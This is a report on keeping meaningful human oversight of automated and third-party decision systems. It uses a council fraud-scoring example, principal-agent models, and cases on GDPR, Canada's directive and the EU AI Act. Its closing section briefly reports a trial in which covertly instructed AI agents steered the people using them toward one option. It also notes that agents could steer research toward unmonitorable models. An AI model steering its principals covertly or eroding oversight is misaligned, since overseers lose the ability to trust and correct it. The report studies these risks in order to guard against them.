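# Keeping meaningful human oversight of decisions delegated to opaque or third-party systems

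## Formal authority and real control

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people monitor what a system produces and intervene when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that is somebody's job, and considers it effective if it makes harm less frequent or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and armed forces rely on it when they hand decisions to software that another organisation built. In most such arrangements a person keeps the right to make the final decision, but may not control what happens in practice.

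In a hypothetical case, a housing officer at a city council handles applications for emergency rent support. The council pays a software firm for a scoring service that rates each application's likelihood of fraud from 0 to 100. The officer sees a score of 87 on one application. The officer cannot see how the score was produced, has eleven minutes for the file, finds nothing in it that would justify disregarding the score, and signs the refusal. The officer would have approved the same application if the score had been 20.

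This is a delegation because the council lets a system or an outside body produce the decision, or the recommendation that in practice settles it. The software firm is the supplier, the outside organisation that builds, hosts or runs the system. The council is the deployer, which uses the system and is formally responsible for the decisions. The officer is the reviewer, who checks outputs and may overrule them. The scoring service is an opaque system, whose user cannot examine the reasons for its outputs.

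The definition of delegation is deliberately wide, because a narrower one would exclude the case once the officer signed the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), takes much the same view. It considers a process in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

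### Three sources of opacity

The officer cannot see how the system produced the 87. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. A company or a state may keep the workings secret, the user may lack the expertise to read them, or the system may be so complex that even an expert cannot break its calculations down into steps a person can follow.

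A contract can fully cure only the opacity that comes from secrecy. A deployer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a right to documents, test access, or even source code. A contract can only partly remedy a lack of expertise. It can provide for training or an outside specialist, but the deployer still needs someone able to judge what the specialist reports. British financial firms have described this gap too, telling the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that they only partly understood AI they used.

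A contract clause cannot make a complex system understandable, because the supplier cannot hand over an explanation it does not have. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell to distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. When a large model is opaque in practice, a competent engineer might understand any one part but never get through the whole, and if the supplier retrains the model every few weeks, a new version arrives before the review of the old one ends. Nobody, including the developers, can understand a system that is opaque in principle. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Small models and systems built from explicit rules can stay readable, so a deployer can address complexity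 by buying a simpler system.

It helps to know whether secrecy or technical complexity makes a system opaque before bargaining over access. A council that wins access to the source code of a large neural network will still have several million numbers that are hard to interpret.

### A model of who really decides

The standard account of how someone can hold the right to decide without controlling the decision comes from economics and concerns organizations rather than machines. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. The two separate because of differences in information. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, they observe, and the board over top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

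Their model has a boss, the principal, and a subordinate, the agent. They face several possible projects that look alike at the outset. Some would do serious damage, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. With probability E she succeeds, and then she picks the best one for her, worth B, whatever the agent proposes. With probability 1 − E she learns nothing. The agent, for his part, learns the facts with probability e and proposes the project that he likes best. On average it brings the principal a fraction a of what her own favourite would have brought, so a measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because his proposal is worth something to her and a blind choice could be a disaster. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff, with g(E) for the cost of checking, is

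E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − g(E)

She does best to check up to the point where a little more checking costs exactly what it brings:

(1 − e·a)·B = g′(E)

The left-hand side is what the principal gains by checking. If she finds out the facts she gets B, but she would have got e·a·B on average without checking, so she gains only the difference.

In this example, the housing officer is the principal and the scoring service is the agent. B is 1, the service has the relevant information in 90% of cases (e = 0.9), and a is also 0.9. The burden of checking is kE²/2, where a larger k means that checking is harder. The formula then becomes E = (1 − ea)/k. In the simplest version of the model, a is the chance that both sides prefer the same outcome, so we can also calculate how often the service settles a case against the officer's preference.

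| Situation | Officer learns the facts (E) | Service settles the case | Service settles it against the officer's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy checking (k = 1) | 0.19 | 73% | 7.3% |
| Hard checking (k = 4) | 0.05 | 86% | 8.6% |
| Easy checking, service informed more often (e = 0.99) | 0.11 | 88% | 8.8% |
| Easy checking, closer agreement (a = 0.99) | 0.11 | 80% | 0.8% |

Opacity works through k. When the reasons behind a score are hard to get at, the officer looks for them less often, and the service settles 86% of cases instead of 73%. Aghion and Tirole identify other factors that have a similar effect, including urgency and overload, where a boss has too many matters to study any of them properly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the point about overload to software agents under the older name "span of control": somebody has to establish how many agents one person can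 reliably oversee before fatigue and errors set in.

A better system also reduces checking. In the table, the officer checks about half as often as before whether e or a is raised. But a service that is informed more often (higher e), while being no closer to what the council wants, passes slightly more unwanted decisions than the inferior service did, whereas one that agrees more closely with the council (higher a) passes almost none. "Higher accuracy" in a sales brochure may mean either improvement.

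These results can occur even when the officer is not lazy. In the third row, the officer's average payoff rises from 0.83 to 0.90, so checking less was the sensible response to a more capable service. This feature of the model is a problem for anyone who hopes to restore control by telling reviewers to be more diligent.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, added an AI system to the model and found that the loss of human effort can outweigh the gain from the AI system. The organisation owns an AI system that finds the best option with probability q, at no cost per case, and employs a human who must work to find anything out. If the AI system's answer takes precedence, then under the simplest cost function the human's effort is 1 − q. With a at 0.9 again, an AI system that finds the answer 80% of the time leaves the organisation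 with a payoff of 0.84, compared with 0.90 if it had no AI system. The organisation is better off with the AI system only once q passes 89%. The example is favourable to the human, who without the AI system works at full effort and never fails, but the direction of the effect does not depend on that. Athey and colleagues describe the temptation to work less as falling "asleep at the wheel". They also find that a human who keeps the final decision never works less than one who has lost it, and generally works more, so formal authority has some value even when the human has little real authority left.

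A system can also gain real authority before any review begins. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's framework to software that gives managers a menu of options and frames the trade-offs between them. A manager may carefully study every option and still have no say over which options were left out.

### Where the model fits a machine badly

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts in less work, so a boss who interferes less gets more initiative. Checking a scoring service less brings no such benefit, and the council that does so saves only its officer's time.

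Software also has no interests of its own for the parameter *a* to describe. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) reviewed the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory and kept the assumption of diverging interests in altered form. Outputs can diverge from what an agency wants because of skewed training data or a badly specified objective, without anyone shirking. On that reading, *a* measures the fit between what the supplier trained the system to predict and what the deployer needs to know. If the fraud score was trained on files that earlier investigators had selected, it may be better at predicting which files get investigated than which are fraudulent.

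Wuttke and colleagues are more doubtful that the principal dictates terms. Agencies buy standard tools from vendors they depend on, and once software has replaced the staff who knew the work, taking the task back becomes hard. In the formula, k gradually rises as the people who could have decided a rent-support case unaided retire or move on.

The most serious practical mismatch between Aghion and Tirole's model and a scoring service is in how they handle ignorance. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas a scoring service ordinarily returns a number for every file. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand atypical cases to a human, since a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built in a way to defer. In the first row of the table, neither side has the answer in 8% of cases. If those cases also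 come with a score, and the officer keeps accepting scores, the service's scores decide 81% of all cases when checking is easy and 95% when it is hard. Some of those scores are little better than noise but look the same as the rest.

The principal in the model also knows e and a and sets her effort accordingly, but the deployer of an opaque system has to guess them. Suppose the council believes that a is 0.99 when it is 0.7. With easy checking, its officer will learn the facts in 11% of cases, when the true figure would justify 37%. Past results may contribute to this mistake. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls the problem masking. If a system is right two times in three and a human corrector catches 70% of its errors, the delivered work is right 90% of the time, and a manager who looks only at that work will credit the system with the corrector's fixes.

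Last, the model treats the deployer and the reviewer as one party. The housing officer has to do the checking and face the awkwardness of an override, while the council and the applicant get the benefit. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had the authority to change its classifications. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Describing all this as a very high k would hide most of what was wrong.

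### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a fuller list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer can reduce it only if four conditions all hold.

The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. How much power the reviewer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the reviewer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where objections go unread, does not count. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had an external advisory group when it used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, but according to the EDPS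 the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be complete, only sufficient for the task. Of the four conditions, Aghion and Tirole model only this one. They assume the other three, since their principal can always overrule the agent, always does what she has decided to do, and always pursues her own interest.

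Self-control is the reviewer's ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

The reviewer must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard to everyone affected. Conflicting duties can undermine these intentions without any malice, as when a personnel manager must both invite only the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the ranking. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the system, but performance targets rewarded the volume of notices. The EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review.

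Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The housing officer lacked adequate knowledge of what lay behind the score, and so on this account was not morally responsible for the error, if it was one, despite having signed for it. Gaube and colleagues describe the same predicament from the organisation's side, as an illusion of control in which people carry the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

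The conditions also interact. Time pressure reduces reviewers' knowledge and, in extreme cases, their power, because the chance to override passes before anyone can act. Requiring reviewers to justify each override may make them more attentive, or may teach them to accept bad outputs to avoid the paperwork. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in rank or expertise so large that the junior person does not speak up, and suggests that similar situations may arise with AI. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because reviewers then gain more by directing their attention elsewhere. Psychologists have found this in experiments, and it is close to what the formula for E predicts.

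Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting", on the grounds that effectiveness comes in degrees and different settings need different amounts. That is reasonable for a definition, but it means a council could declare eleven minutes a file sufficient, and no one could prove it wrong from the four conditions alone.

### Where the person stands

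A person can oversee a system from different positions, and the usual terms obscure the differences between them. With a "human in the loop", the system cannot complete its task until a person approves each case. With a "human on the loop", the system runs freely while a person monitors it and can intervene. Wood and Rebera, who set out both terms, point out that neither guarantees an ability to intervene when it matters; in high-frequency trading, for example, no human is fast enough.

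*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the term "loop" for decision systems already in use. Keeping a colleague in the loop means giving them information, usually without expecting them to act, whereas an engineer's control loop exists to change what happens next. A supplier can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when they are only being kept informed. A plainer test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. An application waits if the person must approve each case, but goes ahead if they are only monitoring.

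Monitoring has a further weakness, which Aghion and Tirole analysed as "contingent delegation". (They use "delegation" more narrowly than this report does, to mean handing over formal authority.) The agent proceeds without asking, and the principal can stop the project later, but she will do so only when the loss from letting it run exceeds the cost of stopping it. She therefore corrects only large errors. That may suit a company's investment projects, but it suits a benefits office less well, because an error that is small relative to the office's budget can be as large as a claimant's rent.

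In the third position, a person supervises the whole system, reviewing aggregate results over days or weeks, and can have the system retrained, restrict its use or withdraw it. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI system's report on one patient's scan, a clinical safety officer follows the trend in false alarms, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. One person may hold more than one of these roles. Gaube and colleagues add a separate compliance layer, whose staff enforce the law and the contract.

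Some sources use "oversight" more narrowly. Sterz and colleagues exclude monitoring of system performance, and the EDPS concentrates on real-time review as the stage where intervention can matter most. The wider usage seems better for opaque systems, because some faults are not visible in a single file. If the fraud score runs too high for applicants from one district, each resulting refusal can look ordinary on its own.

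The calculations also support supervising the system as a whole. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal can invest in closer agreement with her subordinates by training them or restricting what they may do. The equivalent here is retraining or restricting the scoring service. When checking was hard, the service in the example settled 8.6% of cases against the officer's preference. Halving the difficulty of checking lowers that only to 8.1%. Halving the disagreement, by raising a from 0.9 to 0.95, lowers it to 4.3%, even though the officer then checks less than before. These results come from a toy model, and councils cannot set a directly. Still, they suggest that an hour of expert attention achieves more when spent on the system than on a single case, and an officer deciding a single case is not in a position to spend it on the system.

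## Deciding which decisions may be handed over

An organisation has most control over a delegation before it begins, when it can still choose which decisions, or parts of decisions, to hand over. It can choose to keep every decision with people, but this has drawbacks, including longer waits for those who need an answer.

### The case for delegating

Suppose the council in the housing example receives 100,000 claims for rent support a year. Spending eleven minutes on each would take about 18,300 hours, roughly a year's work for eleven officers. Spending a full hour on each would take about sixty officers. A council with only eleven officers must either hurry or make claimants wait, and a correct decision helps little if it arrives after an eviction. Software that settles the easy claims could free the officers for the hard ones.

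Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a broader version of this argument about American government. The procedures that let courts and the public check an agency's work also slow it down and, over time, make it harder to follow. A recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle pollution changed one number but took three years. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks that AI could help agencies process such material and help their overseers question it, and that one audit of an AI system could cover many of the decisions it affects.

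Software can also be more consistent. Two officers may disagree about the same file, whereas a scoring service with fixed settings normally gives identical files the same score. Its mistakes are consistent too, so while an officer who distrusts applicants from one district harms only those whose files that officer reads, a system with the same fault harms every applicant from that district. However, a fault that affects everyone in the same way is easier to detect in the figures, and one correction can remove it.

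Human judgment is opaque as well, as the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concedes in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). People sometimes decide on a feeling alone, may have biases that an algorithm lacks, and struggle to weigh many factors at once. An official can also come up with reasons after making the decision. A tester can submit the same file to a scoring service a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with an official. This is an advantage only for a deployer that has secured the right to run such tests and uses it.

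A score can also seem better reasoned than it is. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes that they lack leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on a cover letter. The assessor may defer to the score because it is easier to defend than an impression, even though the interview was probably better evidence.

### Five questions for sorting decisions

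It helps to break a decision into steps before sorting it, because software may suit some steps and not others. In another of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm at a delivery company uses the customer's rating to select which complaints about couriers to investigate, while a person judges whether each complaint is specific and serious enough. Five questions can then be asked about each step.

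Whether a decision may be handed over depends most obviously on how much harm a wrong output would do. The deployer should measure the harm to the person affected, not the cost to its own budget, and should consider each kind of error separately. Wrongly paying a claim and wrongly refusing one, for example, harm different people by different amounts.

The next consideration is whether the decision can be reversed. A council can restart a payment in a day but cannot give back a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. Whether a decision is reversible in practice depends on how soon the error is found, and on whether the person affected has to find it and complain. A refusal of emergency support is not reversible in practice if an appeal takes nine months.

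The more decisions a system makes, the more harm its errors do in total and the less attention people can give to each decision. A small error in the price of one taxi ride hardly matters, but if software repeats it on every ride a driver takes, it can determine what the driver earns in a year. Having a person approve each price would cost too much.

The deployer then has to ask whether anyone will be able to recognise a wrong output later. A hospital that uses software to forecast tomorrow's demand for beds can check the forecast the next day, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A deployer that cannot recognise errors cannot measure them or teach its reviewers to catch them, so it should not delegate such a decision until it has a way to identify them.

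The last question is whether the score contains a value choice. Suppose that a fraud score is an honest probability p. Refusing an honest claim does harm W, and paying a fraudulent one does harm M. The expected harm from paying is p·M and from refusing is (1 − p)·W, so refusal does less harm only when

p > W / (W + M)

A council that refuses claims at 80% or above is therefore treating a wrongful refusal as four times as bad as a payment to a fraudster. At 50% it treats them as equally bad, and at 95% the refusal as nineteen times as bad. If the software arrives with a default threshold and nobody changes it, the supplier has made this choice for the council. Other value choices come earlier, such as whether "fraud" includes an honest mistake on a form. The Dutch authority adds that focusing on the reviewer can distract an organisation from asking whether it should be making this kind of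 decision at all.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another, so the answers should not be averaged. Software can settle a step whose errors are small, reversible and visible, even at high volume, as long as someone checks a sample. A person should decide where an error would be grave or hard to undo. An accountable body should settle any value choice openly, and software can then apply it. A deployer that cannot afford enough reviewers for the serious decisions has to lower the stakes of each one or accept fewer cases, because giving every reviewer less time would only move the decision back to the software.

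### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has turned questions of this kind into a scoring system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess a system before using it, and links the result to their duties. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when a system only assists an officer who makes the final decision.

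The score comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points that the department scores determines the impact level. The human roles in this table come from the Directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
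|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

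Other duties also increase with the impact level. Training requirements, for example, rise from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, with a check that staff have completed them. The Government of Canada amended the Directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing among the aims. The current questionnaire still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

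The main strength of this arrangement is that a department must answer the questions before it builds the system and again before launch, and publish the results. The scoring is weaker, because adding up all the points can let low scores on other questions hide a grave answer. The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 36% and land in Level II, which doesn't require a person to take part. A real system would also score points elsewhere, but it would need about 27 of them to reach Level III.

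Precautions can also lower the level. Another 41 questions cover measures to reduce risk, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for them may deduct 15% from its risk score. A fraud-scoring system with 95 risk points (56%) would be at Level III, but the deduction would bring it down to about 81 points (48%), which is Level II. The department would then no longer have to let a person make the final decision, perhaps because it had consulted widely and kept good records. Those measures are worthwhile, but they do not replace someone who can notice that a particular refusal is wrong.

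The score can also understate the risk of opaque systems, because the instructions direct departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. If a supplier's failure to answer removes 13 of those 95 points, the system falls to 49% and again to Level II. The tool includes a question about whether a system can explain its outputs, so opacity does have some effect on the score. But a deployer borrowing the Canadian method would do better to treat every unknown as the riskiest answer, which would also give suppliers a reason to reply.

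### Sorting a fraud score

Applying the five questions to the council's fraud score gives a more detailed answer. Suppose that 1,000 of the council's 100,000 yearly claims are fraudulent, and that the service flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and only 5% of the honest ones. It would then flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. If the council refused every flagged claim, about 85% of the tenants it turned away would be honest.

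The council might not notice how many of its refusals are wrong. If a tenth of the wrongly refused tenants appeal and all of them win, the council will record 495 mistakes among 5,850 refusals, an error rate of 8.5% when the true rate is 85%. Its records will also omit the hundred fraudulent claims that the service missed. To learn the true rates, the council would have to investigate a random sample of claims, whatever their scores.

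Once the council divides the work into steps, it can use the score without letting the score settle refusals.

| Step | What a wrong output does | Can the council undo it? | Will the error come to light? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an unflagged claim | Gives public money to a fraudster | Partly, by recovering the money | Only through random checks | Software |
| Select a claim for inquiry | Puts an honest tenant through questioning | Mostly | Usually, during the inquiry | Software |
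| Stop payment during the inquiry | Puts an honest tenant in arrears | Often not | Yes, but perhaps too late | An officer |
| Refuse the claim | May cost an honest tenant their home | Often not | Mainly if the tenant appeals | An officer |
| Set the threshold | Imposes a trade-off that nobody chose | For future claims only | Not from case results alone | Elected councillors |

Spending an hour on each of the 5,850 flagged claims would take less than a third of the time needed to spend eleven minutes on every claim. The officers can use that hour to look for things the service could not know. The Dutch authority mentions a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look suspicious, and an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. A flag is a reason to look at a claim, but it is poor evidence of fraud when most flagged claimants are honest.

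If payments continue during the inquiry, a wrongly flagged claimant faces only an unnecessary interview. Software that selects claims for inquiry still needs limits. If it keeps selecting tenants from the same district, they will face more questions than tenants elsewhere, and investigators will find more fraud there because they look there more often.

### When a score is legally the decision

A court may reject the council's claim that its officers make the decisions. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

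The leading case began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

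The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic of the score because it did not make the loan decision, and the bank, which might have had to explain it, generally did not have the information.

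The ruling matters to deployers because a signature at the bank does not change the legal status of the score that came before it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. A deployer can check its own records for the same pattern by counting how often a bad score is followed by a refusal. A high rate is a warning but not proof, since careful reviewers might have refused the same people without seeing a score. The CJEU set no percentage, and it did not say whether a second phrase it used, "determining role", meant anything different.

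The ruling also has a limited reach. SCHUFA itself decided how to process people's data and sold the results to many customers. A firm that only runs software on a council's instructions is in a different legal position, and the council would be responsible for more.

### When a reviewer does not count

In the same year as the SCHUFA case, which concerned the supplier's score, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the deployer's reviewers in three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One judgment concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity, and then two members of Uber's risk team took the final step under internal protocols.

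A lower court had accepted the required unanimous decision of two employees as meaningful human intervention, the law firm De Clercq reports. The appeal court disagreed, and the barrister Jacob Turner (2023) quotes its finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. The court therefore treated those three deactivations as solely automated.

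The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview can bring in facts that the software never had, and it leaves evidence that someone considered the person's account. Having two reviewers, a unanimity rule and a written protocol did neither. The judgment establishes only that Uber failed to show what the two employees had done in the other cases, not that they had done nothing. A deployer that wants its reviewers to count as real human involvement should therefore record what each of them examined and what could have changed the result.

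The judgments also covered more routine decisions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, those the court considered automated included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and computing "fraud probability scores", so drivers were entitled to information about the logic. In a newer collective claim against Uber, documented on the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak, the organisation WIE International argues that using software to set pay and allocate rides breaches Article 22 outright. If it wins, companies will have to find lawful grounds for decisions that are too numerous for anyone to review individually.

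In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over cases in which it concluded that no person had been involved. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers whom they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while deactivated. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

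The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. It has not said how much of the fine relates to each violation (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The total fine is about 46% of the legal maximum, which is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. According to reports collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it described the fraud suspensions as usually brief and denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports a slightly different claim, that Uber no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. Uber also says that people now review suspensions and that drivers can contest them. The regulator accepts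 that the violations have stopped. By 8 October 2026, Uber had appealed, and no court had given a final ruling.

If the fine stands, it will confirm that a temporary measure can be a significant decision. This matters for classifying the fraud score, because stopping a payment during an inquiry can leave a tenant unable to pay that month's rent, even though it might look like an administrative step.

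### British law and the AI Act

Britain has moved away from the EU's general prohibition. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most automated decisions that significantly affect people, provided the organisation tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

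Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act of Parliament. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it.

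An older duty applies where software only advises a British public authority. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside*, decided in 1976, the House of Lords considered whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. An officer who refuses rent support because of an unexplained score of 87 may have trouble meeting that test, because the officer is supposed to ask whether this claimant is entitled to support, and the score does not measure entitlement.

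The Tameside duty is not demanding, however. Courts largely let the authority decide how much inquiry is enough, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. A council that had tested the service on its own past claims, and told its officers how often a flag was wrong, would be in a much better position than one that had relied on the supplier's brochure. The duty also belongs to public law, so it does not help someone refused by a private bank.

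Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not a particular decision turns out to be automated. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second person adds little if both merely approve what the software has found, as the Uber judgment illustrates.

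The Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Suppliers can argue that a particular system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals. A personal fraud score used to decide benefit claims would therefore be hard to exempt.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Deployers should check the current consolidated text for their date. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply in the meantime.

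### Avoiding the strict category

Organisations have a reason to keep their systems out of any category that carries strict duties. A 2025 White House budget office memo, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a way for people to appeal. According to Caputo, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact.

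The memo defines a system as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that this wording has given the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a loophole. DHS decided that several tools presumed to be high-impact were not, reasoning that its staff do not rely fully on the outputs. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, and the article is openly an opinion piece.

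Froude's main example is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals, assesses whether something is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. DHS says the tool is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

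She goes too far in arguing that nobody can unsee an output, so it always becomes part of the basis for what a person does next. If any influence were enough to make an output a principal basis, the word "principal" would be meaningless. The tower is a stronger example because the agents have no comparable source of information about the places the software leaves out. The memo's wording is also "a" principal basis, which suggests that an output can qualify even when an agent's own judgment does too.

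One test of such a claim is what the officials would have done without the output. If they would have had no reason to go to that stretch of desert, or to open that file, then the software decided that step, even if a person decided the next one. An agency that relies on human review to stay out of the category should also have to show what the review changes, which Uber could not do in Amsterdam. Canada avoids much of this argument because its Directive includes tools that only assist officials. Departments can still dispute a system's score, but they cannot exempt the system on the grounds that an officer signs the decision.

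### Decisions that AI developers reserve for people

The companies that build the most capable AI systems face the same choice about their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines what these companies have published about handing research over to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People, including chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, still set the broad direction and make the major go/no-go decisions.

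The companies have not made clear which of those decisions they will reserve for humans as the agents improve. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not specified which ones. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose a list, with candidates including approving expensive training runs, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents.

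Most of these decisions are easy to sort. Releasing a dangerous model could do grave harm, and a company might be unable to undo it. A company makes few such decisions and can spend days on each, so the usual argument for delegating, that there are too many decisions for people to review, doesn't apply. The pressure to delegate comes instead from the desire to move quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and a company that fears losing its lead will see every wait as lost time.

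Errors in these decisions may also be hard to recognise. A research plan could look reasonable for a long time while steering a company towards models it cannot monitor. The person who approves the decision may also depend on agents for the options and the evidence, as the housing officer depends on the score. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covertly been told to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. A company that reserves a decision for people therefore also has to decide who will prepare the options and whether any of the evidence will come from outside the system under review.

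## Agreeing access and pay with the supplier

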